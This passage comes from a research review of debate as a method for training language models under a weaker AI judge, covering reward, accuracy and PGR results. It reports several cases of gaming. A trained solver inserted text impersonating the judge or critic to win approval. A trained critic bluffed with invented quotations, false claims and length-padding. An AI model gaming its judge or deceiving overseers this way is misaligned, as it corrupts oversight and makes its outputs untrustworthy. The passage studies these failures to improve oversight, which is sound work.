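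In the baseline, the judge sees only Alice's solution. A third version rewards Alice according to the answer key and serves as an approximate ceiling.

An invented example shows why the baseline is vulnerable. Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge approves 60 of the 70 right solutions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.66. If she solved all 100 problems and the judge still approved right solutions at the same rate, it would be 0.86. If she instead found a phrase that made the judge approve 69 of the 70 right solutions and 28 of the 30 wrong ones, it would be 0.97. She would earn more reward than by solving every problem, without getting any better at mathematics.

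To detect this, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. In the example, it drops from 0.64 to 0.14.

In the actual baseline, the reward went up while this coefficient and Alice's accuracy went down. Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

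With Bob in the game, the judge's performance remained stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her solutions late in training no longer showed these tricks, though she still relied on shortcuts.

| Accuracy on held-out problems | % |
|---|---|
| Judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7 |
| Alice at her peak, baseline | 72.6 |
| Alice at her peak, debate | 74.7 |
| Alice at her peak, answer key | 77.3 |

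Kenton and colleagues describe the improvement as a PGR of 45%, but they measure it from the baseline. The usual definition starts from the accuracy of the weak supervisor, here the judge, which gives a PGR of 56% for the baseline and 76% for debate.

Comparing peak scores understates debate's practical advantage. Without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and would not know when to stop training the baseline, so a method whose accuracy stays high is much safer to use.

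Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A baseline with the same learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of Bob's critiques. The reported 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher is also overconfident, as the researchers acknowledge, because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

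### What the critic learns

Bob did not become an honest critic. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also raised trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording. He did this even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, because he always received whatever reward Alice did not. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with fixed models, the critic's choice to agree or object gave the judge information. Training Bob against Alice therefore largely removes that information.

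The outcome was worse without a word limit because the judge favoured long arguments. Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead the critic to exploit the judge unless something restricts the players. The word limit kept Bob from winning through length, but it could also stop him from explaining a subtle error properly.

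A weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to write fewer than 50 words, was easier to exploit in every version. Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge harder to exploit, and her accuracy almost matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, a reply brought no advantage. So extra rounds may be more useful in training than the studies with fixed debaters suggest, at least when the judge is weak.

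The judge may also limit how much a better critic could help. In a separate experiment, Bob trained with ground truth while Alice's model stayed fixed. He learned to classify her solutions fairly well when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy. This resembles the failures with untrained debaters, where judges often ignored a valid objection.

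Another test used prompts that told Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without Bob. This is a mild test because a model can easily learn to ignore a prompt. A model that acquired a hidden goal in earlier training might behave differently.

### Does judge accuracy hold?

Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues with less favourable results. It used a Qwen3 model as debater and a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so the two results may not contradict each other. Still, the strong model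 can clearly become more accurate while the judge gets worse.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* replaces training with a method that takes less compute. A fixed model writes several versions of each turn, and the versions that do best against the opponent are kept. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy in this setup, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. In their own preliminary tests, a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than the baseline. The evidence therefore conflicts on whether the critic has to train too.

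It is also hard to tell whether the debaters have finished learning, because a steady win rate could mean either that neither is improving or that both are improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%, and they saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through tactics. Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires this kind of evidence that training has settled, but the evidence does not rule out exploration hacking.

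*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds very little earlier theoretical work on learning in debate. The closest studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Buzaglo and colleagues, treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. They give the debaters efficient *no-regret* strategies, which over many rounds do almost as well as the best single strategy chosen in hindsight. But both assume an optimisation procedure that can search a space of arguments too large to list, and training a language model may not search it well enough.

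The published work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed here consists of proposals and experiments, not accounts of how they trained a released assistant. Arcadia Alignment expects developers to use such protocols more as tasks become too hard to supervise directly. It worries that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become convincing faster than they become accurate. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be most useful on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research and summaries of long documents, but have so far tested their method only on mathematics.
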